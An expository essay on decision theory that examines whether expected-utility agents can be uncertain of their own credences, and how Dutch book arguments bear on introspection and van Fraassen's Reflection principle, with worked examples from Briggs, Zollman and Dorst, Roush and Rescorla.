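# Self-trust in expected-utility maximisers: how to test for it, how its absence can be exploited, and what can be done

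## Credences, expected value and an agent who cannot see her own opinions

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent who follows it has opinions about how likely various outcomes are and preferences among them. She picks the act that does best on average, weighting each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is. All her choices therefore depend on her opinions, which most of decision theory takes for granted. Since the 1980s, some researchers, mostly philosophers of probability, have studied what follows if she doubts the opinions she will act on tomorrow, or does not know exactly which opinions she is acting on now.

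A lack of self-trust matters to decision theory because it can lead an agent who obeys every law of probability to accept bets that leave her poorer however the world turns out. Explaining how requires a little formal setup.

### One small bet

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent's credence function assigns a credence to every claim she has a view about. Her credences are probabilistic if they obey three rules: none is below 0, every necessary truth gets 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true is the sum of her credences in each.

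An expectation is the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by the agent's credences. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a ticket that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. If an agent has credence 0.8 in rain, her expectation of the payoff is 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £0 = 80p. Suppose the ticket costs 70p. If she buys it, she gains 30p if it rains and loses 70p if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 70p = 10p. Declining has an expectation of zero, so she buys, as she would at any price below 80p. In general, if c is her credence function and a quantity X takes the value X(w) in possible world w, her expectation of X is the sum over all worlds of c(w) × X(w). An expected-utility maximiser is an agent who always picks an available act whose utility has the highest expectation.

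Utility here means how much she cares about an outcome, and money is only a stand-in for it. In an example from Schwarz, the bus fare is £1.70, you have £1.50, and a stranger offers to take your £1.50 and toss a coin, paying you £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. The offer is terrible in money terms, but you might sensibly take it if the alternative is a fifty-minute walk in the rain. To avoid this complication, the examples below assume an agent who values only money and values every penny equally.

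Buying a bet can also change the probability that it wins. Someone confident that she will buy no bets today should not pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if she buys none, because buying the ticket makes the claim false. This doesn't happen with most bets about the weather or a coin, but it can when a bet concerns the agent herself.

An agent's conditional credence is her credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. Her credence in A given B is her credence in "A and B" divided by her credence in B. If she has credence 0.5 that it will be windy and 0.3 that it will be windy and rainy, her credence in rain given wind is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, uses bets that the parties call off, with no money changing hands, if B turns out false. The price at which such a bet on A has an expected value of zero is her credence in A given B. When she learns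 B and nothing more, the standard rule, called conditionalising, is that her old credences given B become her new credences.

### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee her a loss. In the simplest kind, she makes all the bets at once. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, imagine an agent with credence 0.75 that a coin will land heads and also credence 0.75 that it will land tails. A bookie sells her a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 75 cents, and another that pays $1 on tails for 75 cents. Each price equals her expectation of the payoff, so she considers each purchase fair. But she has paid $1.50 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, so she loses 50 cents however the coin lands.

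Suppose she tries to protect herself by dividing each credence by their sum, 1.5, and paying only 50 cents a ticket. If she does this only when a bookie is in the room, as Zollman and Dorst point out, she still has the fault and has only avoided its exposure. If she does it every time she acts, her real credence was 0.5 all along, and 0.75 was just a number she used to calculate it. This reply matters for what follows because it ties credences to action, by treating them as the numbers an agent actually chooses by. Whether she is aware of them is still an open question.

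A bookie must also have no better evidence than the agent. Anyone who has seen the coin land can take money from someone who hasn't, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with the loser's opinions.

Agents with probabilistic credences are safe from books like the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the proof to Lehman and Kemeny, who found it independently in 1955. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so if every bet the agent accepts has an expectation of zero or more, the whole collection does too, and it cannot lose in every world she thinks possible. This proof assumes that all the expectations come from a single credence function, so it does not protect an agent whose choices come from one credence function in some worlds and a different one in others.

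### Doubting tomorrow's opinions, and not knowing today's

Such variation can arise in two ways. First, an agent may doubt the expectations she will hold later. Someone who is about to spend an afternoon with a gifted car salesman may think that her estimate of the car's value this evening will be less accurate than her estimate this morning. She knows what she thinks now, but she doubts whether she should be guided by what she will think later.

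She may also be unable to tell what her current expectations are, because her credences are opaque, meaning that she is not certain of their values. An introspective agent is certain of her own current credences, so if her credence in a claim is t, she has credence 1 that her credence is t. Briggs, who calls such an agent a "perfect introspecter", assumes introspection from the outset, as does much of the older literature on self-doubt.

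Whether anyone can have opaque credences is disputed, but expected-utility theory can easily describe an agent who does. Isaacs and Levinstein observe in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024) that applying the theory requires the agent's credences, but she need not be certain what they are. Zollman and Dorst liken such credences to a black box. When someone offers the agent a bet, she consults the box and gets a yes or a no. The answer fits her credences even though she never sees them.

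### How to read a credence table

To represent this, we need possible worlds that settle both the facts outside the agent (rain or no rain) and her credences. A credence table then has one row for each world, listing the credences she has if that world is the actual one. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two worlds, *a* and *b*. The numbers in the example stand for the credences that some ambiguous body of evidence supports, but we can equally read them as an agent's credences.

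| If the actual world is | credence in *a* | credence in *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose *a* is actual, so the agent's credence in *a* is 0.7. The claim "my credence in *a* is 0.7" is true in world *a* and false in world *b*, where her credence in *a* is 0.4. Her credence in that claim is therefore the same as her credence in *a*, 0.7, which means she is uncertain what her own credence is. Dorst and colleagues call credences like these "modest".

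The same check works for any table. The agent is introspective at a world if every world to which its row gives a credence above zero has that same row. If any of those worlds has a different row, she leaves open that her credences are different from what they actually are.

Jane, an invention of Isaacs and Levinstein, is the first of two agents worth having in detail. Her credence in rain is either high, at 0.6, or low, at 0.4, and she is not sure which. Four worlds cover the possibilities. The two high worlds share a row and so do the two low ones, so her table needs only two:

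| If Jane's credence in rain is | rain-high | rain-low | dry-high | dry-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two rain worlds add up to 0.6 in the high row and 0.4 in the low row, as they should. Jane's credence that she is high is the sum of the rain-high and dry-high columns, which is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 in the high row and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in the low row. So in either case she gives equal credence to being high and being low. Each row is a valid probability function, and an observer who knew only the numbers in it would find nothing wrong.

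Jane does not treat rain as 50 per cent likely, even though 0.5 is the expected value of her credence in rain. She is half confident that her credence is 0.6 and half confident that it is 0.4, so she is certain that it is not 0.5. If she started paying up to 50 cents, and no more, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her credence would be 0.5 and the table would be wrong. As it stands, if her credence is 0.6 she buys the ticket at 50 cents, since she expects 60 cents from it, and if her credence is 0.4 she turns it down. Before the offer comes, she has no better than even confidence about which she will do.

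"Jane's credence in rain" is a description, like "the number of coins in the jar", and it picks out 0.6 in some worlds and 0.4 in others. Jane is certain that her credence in rain is whatever it is, but she is not certain that it is 0.6. Her expectation of tomorrow's rainfall in inches may also differ between these worlds, so she can have credences and expectations about that expectation too.

### The coin agent

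Jane is opaque by assumption, but Zollman and Dorst describe a second agent who has to be opaque because of something she knows about herself.

Today she has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will fail to update and stay at 0.5. One might picture a bell that rings only on heads, and an agent who always notices the ring and never notices the silence. She knows all of this about herself today, and she will go on knowing it tomorrow. Her credences tomorrow are these:

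| If the coin lands | credence in heads | credence in tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 | 0 |
| tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Today her credences are 0.5 and 0.5 in both worlds, and she is certain of that. Tomorrow, if the coin has landed tails, she cannot be certain what her credence in heads is, provided that her credences are probabilistic and she still knows how she updates. Her credence in heads will then be 0.5. Suppose she were certain of this. She knows that she has credence 0.5 in heads only if the coin landed tails, so she would conclude that it did, and her credence in heads would drop to 0, which contradicts the supposition that it is 0.5. The tails row of the table shows her uncertainty. She gives 0.5 to the heads world, where her credence in heads is 1, so she has credence 0.5 that she is certain of heads.

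She could remain introspective only by losing some of that knowledge. Zollman and Dorst also construct this variant, by adding a third world in which the coin lands heads and she fails to notice. She gives that world no credence today, but tomorrow, if the coin lands tails, she gives it 0.5. She can then be certain that she is at 0.5 without being able to infer that the coin landed tails. However, this means that tomorrow she takes seriously a possibility that she has ruled out today. Zollman and Dorst call her the unstable agent, unlike the coin agent, who never changes her mind about how she updates.

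### Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection, the principle that, given that one's later credence in a claim is r, one's credence in it now should be r. Briggs describes an agent who obeys this principle as treating her future self as an expert. There is also a version for present credences, with "present" in place of "later".

If an agent does not know what her later credence in a claim will be, Reflection implies that her credence now must equal her expectation of her later credence. This condition is often easier to check than Reflection itself. It follows because, under Reflection, her present credence in the claim, given that her later credence will be r, is r. The average of the possible values of r, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is therefore both her present credence and her expectation of the later one. In Zollman and Dorst's example,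 an agent has credence 0.5 that she will learn a fact that would put her at 0.6, and credence 0.5 that she will learn its opposite, which would put her at 0.2. To satisfy Reflection, her credence today must be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

An ordinary agent who will see how the coin lands passes. She expects her credence in heads to be 1 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, which averages to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, her credence today. The coin agent's credence in heads is also 0.5 today, but she expects it to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 tomorrow.

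Conditional on her later credence in heads being 1, her current credence in heads is 1, as the conditional form of Reflection requires. Conditional on her later credence being 0.5, which can happen only if the coin lands tails, her current credence in heads is 0, but Reflection requires it to be 0.5.

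## Deciding whether an agent can be uncertain of her own credences

An agent like Jane or the coin agent can exist only if it is possible to have credences without being certain what they are. Some philosophers think this is impossible, or nearly impossible. Others think it happens but is always irrational. If they are right, the coin agent should find out what her credences are.

### Reasons to think it happens

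Isaacs and Levinstein note that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Larger mistakes about one's own credences also seem possible. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he is not confident of it. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, cites experiments in which people favoured some job applicants over others when the résumés differed only in the racial association of the name. Many people with such a bias would sincerely deny it. Roush thinks they are wrong about their own beliefs, because being willing to act on a claim is part of believing it.

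People who are uncertain of their own credences can discover what they think by watching what they do. Isaacs and Levinstein quote E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?"

In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson gave a more general argument, which applies even to careful agents with no reason to deceive themselves. A condition is luminous if an agent can know that it obtains whenever it does, and Williamson argued that no non-trivial condition is luminous. *Losing confidence in luminosity* (Goldstein and Waxman 2020) sets out a version of his argument based on how confident the agent is.

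Williamson's argument concerns someone who starts off cold and slowly warms up. Her coldness falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01, and she counts as feeling cold down to 0.50 but not at 0.49. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous, meaning that whenever she feels cold she can know it, and that she takes every chance to know it. Then at 0.50 she knows that she feels cold. Her confidence that she feels cold fades gradually as she warms up, so it is almost as high at 0.49 as at 0.50. Williamson's safety principle says that if she knows something, it must also be true in any nearby situation where she is about equally confident of it, since otherwise her confidence isn't reliably based. But at 0.49 she doesn't feel cold, so at 0.50 she didn't know that she felt cold, which contradicts the supposition.

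The same reasoning seems to work for credences. If an agent watches the sky clear and her credence in rain falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in tiny steps, there is a last step at which that credence is above one half. Her confidence that it is above one half is about the same at that step as at the next, when it no longer is.

"Confidence" in this argument means how far someone relies on a claim in deciding what to do, not her credence in it. Goldstein and Waxman adapt an example of Williamson's in which Billy knows that 99 of the 100 balls in a bag are red. His credence that the next ball will be red is 0.99, yet he pays $1 for a ticket that wins $1,000 if it is black. He isn't relying on the ball being red, so his confidence that it will be red is close to zero. An argument about knowledge and confidence therefore doesn't show directly that an agent's credences about her credences should be less than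 1. To show that, Williamson needs a further argument, which Isaacs and Levinstein report, that no non-trivial condition has probability 1 on the agent's evidence whenever it obtains.

The safety principle is the weakest step in the argument against luminosity. It requires a known claim to be true even where the agent would be slightly less confident of it, and critics suspect that this repeats the faulty reasoning of the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed one at a time from a heap. Goldstein and Waxman also reject the principle, but they argue that luminosity fails without it, as long as knowledge requires high confidence. They define confidence as the objective chance that the agent relies on the claim in nearby situations.

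### What sort of thing a credence is

Roush follows Frank Ramsey, who identified a credence with a disposition to act, such as being willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She is replying to the objection that a hidden credence makes no sense. If a credence is the strength of a feeling, it is hard to see how anyone could have one that she couldn't feel. Roush denies that credences are feelings, because a feeling doesn't explain why beliefs make people act.

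Philosophers understand the link between credences and such dispositions in two ways. Realists think a credence is a psychological state that helps cause the agent's choices. On this view, she can be wrong about her credence just as she can be wrong about whether she is angry or merely tired. Constructivists think a credence is only a number that summarises her preferences. Opacity looks odder on this view, since she could apparently find out her credence by asking herself what she would pay.

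But people are often wrong about what they would do. Roush points out that plenty of people have sincerely believed "I would never do that" and then done it. An agent can bet on how she will bet. If she wagers that she won't pay 60 cents for the rain ticket and then pays it, she has lost a bet about her own dispositions. She might turn the ticket down just to win the wager. To remedy this, Brian Skyrms proposed making the stakes on the rain much higher than those on the wager.

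So constructivists can accept opacity too, though they have a good answer to the point about decimal places. If nothing in an agent's preferences separates 0.523924357 from 0.523924358, a constructivist can deny that she has one of these credences rather than the other, so there is no fact for her to be ignorant of. The attorney and the biased employer are harder to dismiss, because their choices differ from those they expect to make.

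### Uchii's bet

Even if an agent can be uncertain of her own credences, such uncertainty might be irrational. *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* (Uchii, 1973) uses a bet to argue that a coherent agent has credence p in a claim if and only if she is certain that her credence in it is p.

Suppose that Jane's credence in rain is 0.6, but she has only 0.5 credence that it is 0.6. She will then sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays the holder $1 if her credence in rain is 0.6. Since it is, she has to pay out $1 and loses 50 cents. In general, an agent whose credence in the truth about her own credence is z loses 1 − z dollars on each such ticket. An agent who is certain that her credence is 0.6 when it isn't loses more than Jane, because she will pay a full dollar for a worthless ticket.

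Roush compares this with a bet on a coin that has landed but is still covered. If it landed heads, anyone who bet on tails will lose, but nobody would call that a Dutch book, since for all the bettor knew the coin might have landed tails. Jane's loss is guaranteed only if we hold fixed that her credence in rain is 0.6, which is what she is betting on. We should instead hold fixed the price at which she makes this bet. That price depends on her credence that her credence in rain is 0.6, which is 0.5 in both rows of her table. In the worlds where her credence in rain is 0.4, she sells the same ticket, pays nothing and keeps the 50 cents.

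Rescorla makes the same criticism, and it seems decisive. To be sure of winning this bet, the bookie would have to know which row Jane is in, which Jane herself doesn't know. So Uchii's bet isn't a sure loss on the ordinary definition, though that definition can be disputed. Anna Mahtani, for instance, thinks that a real Dutch book must produce a loss even when we reinterpret the non-logical words in the bets. Isaacs and Levinstein still find it disturbing that Jane, given the credences she actually has, cannot win such a bet. They respond by changing the theory of how she should choose, while letting her remain uncertain of her credences.

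### A principle for agents who may be wrong about themselves

Jordan Howard Sobel gave a subtler betting argument in 1987 for the version of Reflection that concerns present credences. This principle implies that if an agent is certain that her credence in rain is 0.6, then it is 0.6, so it rules out being certain but mistaken about one's own credences.

Sobel's bookie looks for an agent who puts two prices on the same thing. Suppose her conditional credence in rain, given that her credence in rain is 0.4, is 0.6. The bookie sells her a $1 rain ticket for 60 cents and promises a refund if her credence turns out not to be 0.4. If it is 0.4, he buys a rain ticket back from her for 40 cents and makes 20 cents whether or not it rains. A small side bet on what her credence is gives him a profit if it is not 0.4.

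Roush replies with a different principle, No Gratuitous Interference, for connecting an agent's credences with her opinions about them. If c is the agent's credence function, the principle requires that c(A | c(A) = x) = c(A), whereas Reflection requires that c(A | c(A) = x) = x. She thinks the mere fact that someone has a certain credence is no reason for her to have that credence or a different one. The principle applies only when the agent has no relevant opinion about how well her credences match the facts, so it doesn't apply to a witness who is 95 per cent sure that she has identified the culprit and then learns that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident.

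Jane follows this principle. In the high row, her credence in rain given that her credence is 0.4 is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and it is also 0.6 given that her credence is 0.6. In the low row, both conditional credences are 0.4. So she will pay 60 cents for Sobel's ticket only in worlds where the bookie must refund her. In the worlds where the sale stands, she won't pay more than 40 cents, so the bookie can't sell her the ticket at 60 cents and buy it back at 40.

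Roush overstates her result when she concludes that anyone who follows the principle is completely safe from sure loss, however little she knows about her own credences. Her argument covers bets on the weather and bets on Jane's credence, but not single bets whose payoff depends on both. Jane would accept some bets of this kind if her credence were low and refuse them if it were high. By choosing them carefully, a bookie can guarantee a profit without knowing whether her credence is high or low. So Jane's ignorance of her credences can harm her, even though they are still probabilistic in every world.

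Being uncertain of one's own credences can sometimes be useful. Roush gives the example of someone choosing between job candidates who may be biased against women. If she is certain that she is unbiased, she takes no precautions and gets a payoff of 4 if she is right and −3 if she is wrong. If she is unsure, she hides the candidates' names, which has a small downside, and gets 1 if she is unbiased and 3 if she is biased. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent who wants to avoid the worst outcome does better to be unsure.

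### The odd sentence

Zollman and Dorst discuss another objection, which van Fraassen raised in 2023. An agent with opaque credences could apparently find herself saying, "It's 40 per cent likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is." This resembles G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but is absurd to assert.

Zollman and Dorst answer that the sentence sounds absurd because we assume that its first half reliably expresses the speaker's credence, and that she knows this. She could then learn what she thinks by listening to herself. The sentence no longer sounds odd if she doubts that her words reliably express her credence. Someone might sensibly say that she isn't sure what she thinks, that she would guess 40 per cent if pressed, and that her real opinion could be 30 or 50.

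This reply faces a difficulty, because an agent can learn her credences from her own choices. Suppose the coin agent knows that whatever number she gives will be her true credence. Tomorrow, if the coin has landed tails, she says "0.5", realises that she would have said "1" if it had landed heads, and concludes that it landed tails, which ends her opacity. The same happens whenever she makes a choice that she knows she would have made with only one of her possible credences. Zollman and Dorst argue that for opacity to survive such choices, there must be some noise between what she thinks and what she does.

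One model of this noise comes from cognitive science. When the agent needs to act, her mind draws a few samples, each of which comes up "rain" with a probability equal to her credence in rain, and she acts on the proportion that do. Suppose Jane thinks her credence is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and three of her five samples come up "rain". This result is 1.5 times as likely if her credence is 0.6, so her confidence that it is 0.6 should rise only from 50 to 60 per cent.

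### Not knowing what one ought to think

An agent can also know exactly what her credences are and still wonder whether they are rational. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses himself as an example. He is 70 per cent confident of his paper's thesis, and he is certain that this is his credence. But he has been overconfident about past papers, so he is 75 per cent confident that the rational credence is 0.7 and 25 per cent confident that it is 0.6. His expectation of the rational credence is therefore 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675, slightly below his actual credence.

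A credence table can represent an agent's uncertainty about her own credences or about which credences are rational, but each kind of uncertainty conflicts with a version of Reflection. Suppose that, given that a function c is her credence function, her credence in every claim must be whatever c assigns to it. This rule applies to the claim that c is her credence function. Given that claim, her credence in it must be 1, so c must also assign it 1. An agent who obeys the rule is therefore certain what her credences are. If we replace "her credence function" with "the rational credence function", the same argument shows that a rational agent who obeys the rule is certain which credences are rational. Zollman and Dorst note that present Reflection leads to introspection even when stated one claim at a time, provided that it holds for every claim. Anyone who allows either kind of uncertainty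 must therefore reject the corresponding version of Reflection.

The betting arguments don't carry over so easily to uncertainty about which credences are rational. In Dorst's example his actual credence is 0.7 in every world, so all his choices come from a single credence function, and no set of bets offered at one time can guarantee him a loss. A bookie can exploit variation in the rational credences only if the agent's own credences vary with them. Dorst can also stay uncertain without any noise, because acting could show him what his credences are but not what they ought to be.

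### When a model should allow opacity

A model of a particular decision should let the agent be uncertain of her credences if, after she accounts for everything she has noticed herself say and do, more than one row of her credence table could still be hers and those rows call for different acts. Uncertainty about the ninth decimal place of a credence usually fails this test, because changing that digit by one changes the value of a $1 ticket by a billionth of a dollar, although it would matter if she were betting on the exact value of her credence. The employer passes easily, because one choice between two candidates tells her little about whether she is biased, and her bias determines whether she should hide the names.

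## Deciding when to rely on one's future expectations

An agent can know exactly what she thinks today and still wonder whether to defer to what she will think tomorrow. The Reflection principle requires her to defer, which seems like bad advice if she expects to be drunk or forgetful. But van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates the principle will accept bets that together guarantee her a loss, and it is hard to say where his argument goes wrong.

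### Van Fraassen's bets

Changing one's mind does not by itself make one exploitable. Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, thinks less of them the next day and sells them at $18. He loses $1,000, but he is only cutting his losses. But if he had been certain when he bought the shares that he would be happy to sell them at $18 the next day, paying $20 would have been foolish. Van Fraassen's argument extends this point to an agent who merely thinks her opinion might change in a particular way.

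A customer is about to spend an afternoon with a persuasive car salesman. This morning her credence that the car will last the year is 0.5. She thinks he has an even chance of talking her up to 0.8, and that otherwise she will stay at 0.5. She also thinks that whether he succeeds has nothing to do with the car's quality. So her credence that the car will last, given that she ends up at 0.8, is still 0.5, whereas Reflection requires it to be 0.8.

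A bookie who knows this about her plans three bets. In the morning he buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the car lasts the year. The sale is cancelled unless her credence that the car will last ends up at 0.8. She considers the price fair, because her credence that the car will last, given that she ends up at 0.8, is 0.5. He also gets her to bet 15 cents, at even odds, that she will end up at 0.8. If she is at 0.8 that evening, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, which is what she then thinks it is worth. Otherwise he makes no further bet.

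| Her gain or loss, in cents | Persuaded, car lasts | Persuaded, car breaks down | Not persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning: sells the ticket for 50 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Morning: side bet on her later credence | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| Evening: buys the ticket back for 80 | +20 | −80 | no bet |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 |

Without the side bet, she would lose 30 cents if the salesman persuaded her and nothing if he didn't. The side bet spreads the loss over both cases. In general, if s is her credence in a claim given that her later credence in it will be r, she loses the difference between r and s, multiplied by her credence that she will end up at r. If s is higher than r, the bookie reverses every bet. He can therefore exploit any violation of Reflection, as long as she gives some credence to ending up at r. He needs to know her credences in both the morning and the evening, but he needs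 no special knowledge of cars.

### Later opinions that don't deserve deference

Philosophers have answered with cases in which following Reflection would be absurd, and Briggs sorts them by what goes wrong. In David Christensen's 1991 example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent confident now that you can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence that you can. The example shows that the cause of a later credence may be unrelated to whether the claim is true.

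Reflection can fail even for people who expect to stay rational, as William Talbott's example shows. You are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner but remember that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your credence that you had it tonight will then be 0.1. That is sensible for someone who has forgotten, but it would be silly to adopt it now, while you are looking at the plate. Your later self can reason faultlessly and still not deserve deference, because she has less evidence.

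Frank Arntzenius described a case in which you lose certainty without forgetting anything. Some monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to escort you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the path, you are certain where you are. After you arrive, your memories of the mountains will be genuine, but you won't be able to tell them from the false ones you would have had after a sea voyage, so your credence that you came by the mountains will drop to 0.5. It will drop only because the monks would have replaced your memories if you had gone by sea. Knowing on the path that this will happen gives you no reason to doubt that you are in the mountains.

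Misleading evidence is different, because it may still be worth something. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that once he tells you, you will be certain that he knows. So if he says "heads", your credence in heads will be 1. There is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.1 chance that he is guessing, in which case he is right half the time. Given that you will end up at 1, your credence in heads now should therefore be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which is close to your later credence but slightly lower.

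Briggs rejects one supposed counterexample, adapted from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes he has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. He knows that most scientists in his position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks he should follow Reflection now rather than stand by his hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. If he is 90 per cent sure that sound evidence will lower his credence to 0.01, his credence today can't be higher than 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. To distrust a later opinion, an agent needs some reason to think the change will be for the worse.

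### Two people and one bank account

If the counterexamples are right, something must be wrong with van Fraassen's argument. Christensen replied that a bookie can exploit two people in the same way. Suppose a husband has credence 0.5 that the car will last and his wife has credence 0.8. The bookie buys a ticket from him for 50 cents that pays $1 if the car lasts, and sells it to her for 80. Their joint account is 30 cents poorer whatever happens to the car. This doesn't show that either of them is irrational, or that the husband should adopt his wife's opinion whenever he learns what it is. Christensen thinks a person's opinions at different times can also conflict without making her irrational, because she never holds them all at once.

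Fuchs and Schack accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They think the couple do have a problem and should talk until they agree. Reflection, on their account, is a tool for detecting such conflicts and leaves open which opinion should change. In their example, someone thinks she has a 0.01 chance of an accident if she drives home drunk, but knows that when she is drunk she will put it at one in a million. She can remove the conflict by staying sober, or she can give her car keys to a friend, which leaves her incoherent but unable to act on it. Yet if she is sure she will get drunk, she should hand over the keys. She does so because she trusts the first figure and not the second, and it is hard to find a mistake in what she believes while sober.

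Both physicists belong to a school that treats quantum probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief and still uses the betting argument. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, derives Reflection from the demand that a gambler avoid a sure loss. That derivation leaves out the side bet, so it shows only that the gambler loses if her later credence turns out to be r.

Briggs disagrees with Christensen for another reason. If a person's earlier and later opinions were no more connected than those of two strangers, she could not make plans or carry a chain of reasoning from one day to the next. Briggs also wants to keep David Lewis's very similar betting argument for conditionalising, which uses the same three bets with "she learns E" in place of "she ends up at 0.8". Briggs therefore needs to explain why Lewis's argument works when the other doesn't.

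### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs argues that Dutch books can exploit two different conditions, incoherence and self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. Self-doubt is the suspicion that one's opinions are incoherent or will become so. A person who believes that she holds those two beliefs about the rain doubts herself in this sense, and she may be right. An agent with good evidence of her own failings ought to have self-doubt.

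Briggs tells the two apart by taking the bets the agent actually accepts and working out how they would pay in every possible world, including worlds where her credences are different and she would have refused them. The agent who buys tickets on heads and on tails for 75 cents each fails this test, because the two tickets lose her 50 cents in every world, whatever she believes there. The customer passes, because her bets would win in some worlds. Suppose the salesman fails to persuade her, so that she makes only the two morning bets and loses 15 cents. In a world where he persuades her and the car breaks down, the same two bets win 50 + 15 = 65 cents. She could never collect this money, because in that world she would also have bought the ticket back. In Lewis's book, the bets that come into force depend on the evidence she receives. If she can't be wrong about her evidence, they lose in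 every world that fits what she has learned. So violating conditionalisation is incoherent, while violating Reflection shows only that the agent doubts herself.

This test has a flaw, which Anna Mahtani pointed out in 2012 and which Rescorla also thinks is serious. Suppose the customer will know for certain this evening whether she is at 0.8. What she learns will then include either "I am at 0.8" or "I am not at 0.8", and the test considers only worlds where what she learns is true. Her bets lose in all of those worlds, so the test classes her as incoherent. But knowing what her credence is doesn't make it more trustworthy. Someone who has taken LSQ may know how confident she is that she can fly, and she was still right to distrust that confidence beforehand.

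### What the bookie has to know

Rescorla objects that van Fraassen's argument assumes the bookie can always tell whether the customer's credence is 0.8 in the evening. Suppose she has been persuaded, but he thinks she hasn't and goes home. If the car then breaks down, she keeps the 65 cents from the morning, so her loss was never guaranteed. Rescorla imagines van Fraassen replying that the customer surely knows her own credence, and that it is only fair to let the bookie know whatever she knows. But Rescorla doesn't accept that she must know it, because people can be wrong about their own credences.

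Rescorla then considers situations in which the agent and the bookie both become certain of the same piece of evidence, which may be false. Suppose they both become certain that her credence that the car will last is 0.8. If she conditionalises on this, that credence becomes 0.5, which is what it already was conditional on the claim. She is then certain that her credence is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, and she refuses to buy the ticket back for 80 cents. Rescorla proves that if we count such outcomes as possible, no set of bets in these situations guarantees a loss for an agent who has probabilistic credences and conditionalises, whether or not she satisfies Reflection. An agent who updates in any other way can still face a sure loss. This is the asymmetry Briggs was looking for, and it doesn't depend on her test.

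However, this result makes the loss uncertain but barely reduces its expected size. Suppose that when the salesman has persuaded her, the bookie recognises it 99 times out of 100. By her own morning credences, the two morning bets are fair, and buying the ticket back costs her 30 cents more than it is worth. She gives this a probability of 0.5 × 0.99, so her expected loss is 14.85 cents instead of 15. She loses the money because of the credence she will have in the evening, and her doubts in the morning let her foresee the loss.

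Long before Rescorla wrote, van Fraassen (1995) replied to earlier critics. Many of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen generalised Reflection and defended it without Dutch books, so Rescorla's criticism of the bets does not apply to this defence. He argued that anyone who conditionalises must satisfy Reflection. Jonathan Weisberg found a gap in this argument, as both Briggs and Rescorla note. The conclusion follows only if the agent is certain that she will conditionalise and that she will know her own credences when she does, but an agent who has conditionalised all her life might still suspect that she won't tomorrow.

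### When Reflection follows from conditionalising

Briggs turns these missing conditions into a principle she calls Qualified Reflection. Under this principle, an agent should satisfy Reflection if she is certain that she will update by conditionalising and that she will become certain only of true evidence. Briggs also assumes introspection, and that exactly one of the agent's possible pieces of evidence is true.

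Suppose an agent will see one of three equally likely test results, A, B or C. Her credence in some claim is 0.6 given A, 0.6 given B and 0.3 given C. If she is certain that she will conditionalise on the true result, she is certain that she will end up at 0.6 if and only if the result is A or B. Her credence in the claim given A or B is 0.6, the average of her credences given each. So her credence in the claim, given that she will end up at 0.6, is also 0.6. The same reasoning works for any number of possible results, because every result that would lead her to a credence of r already supports the claim to degree r. It doesn't work for the coin agent because, if the bell's silence counts as evidence of tails, she knows that she will fail to conditionalise on it.

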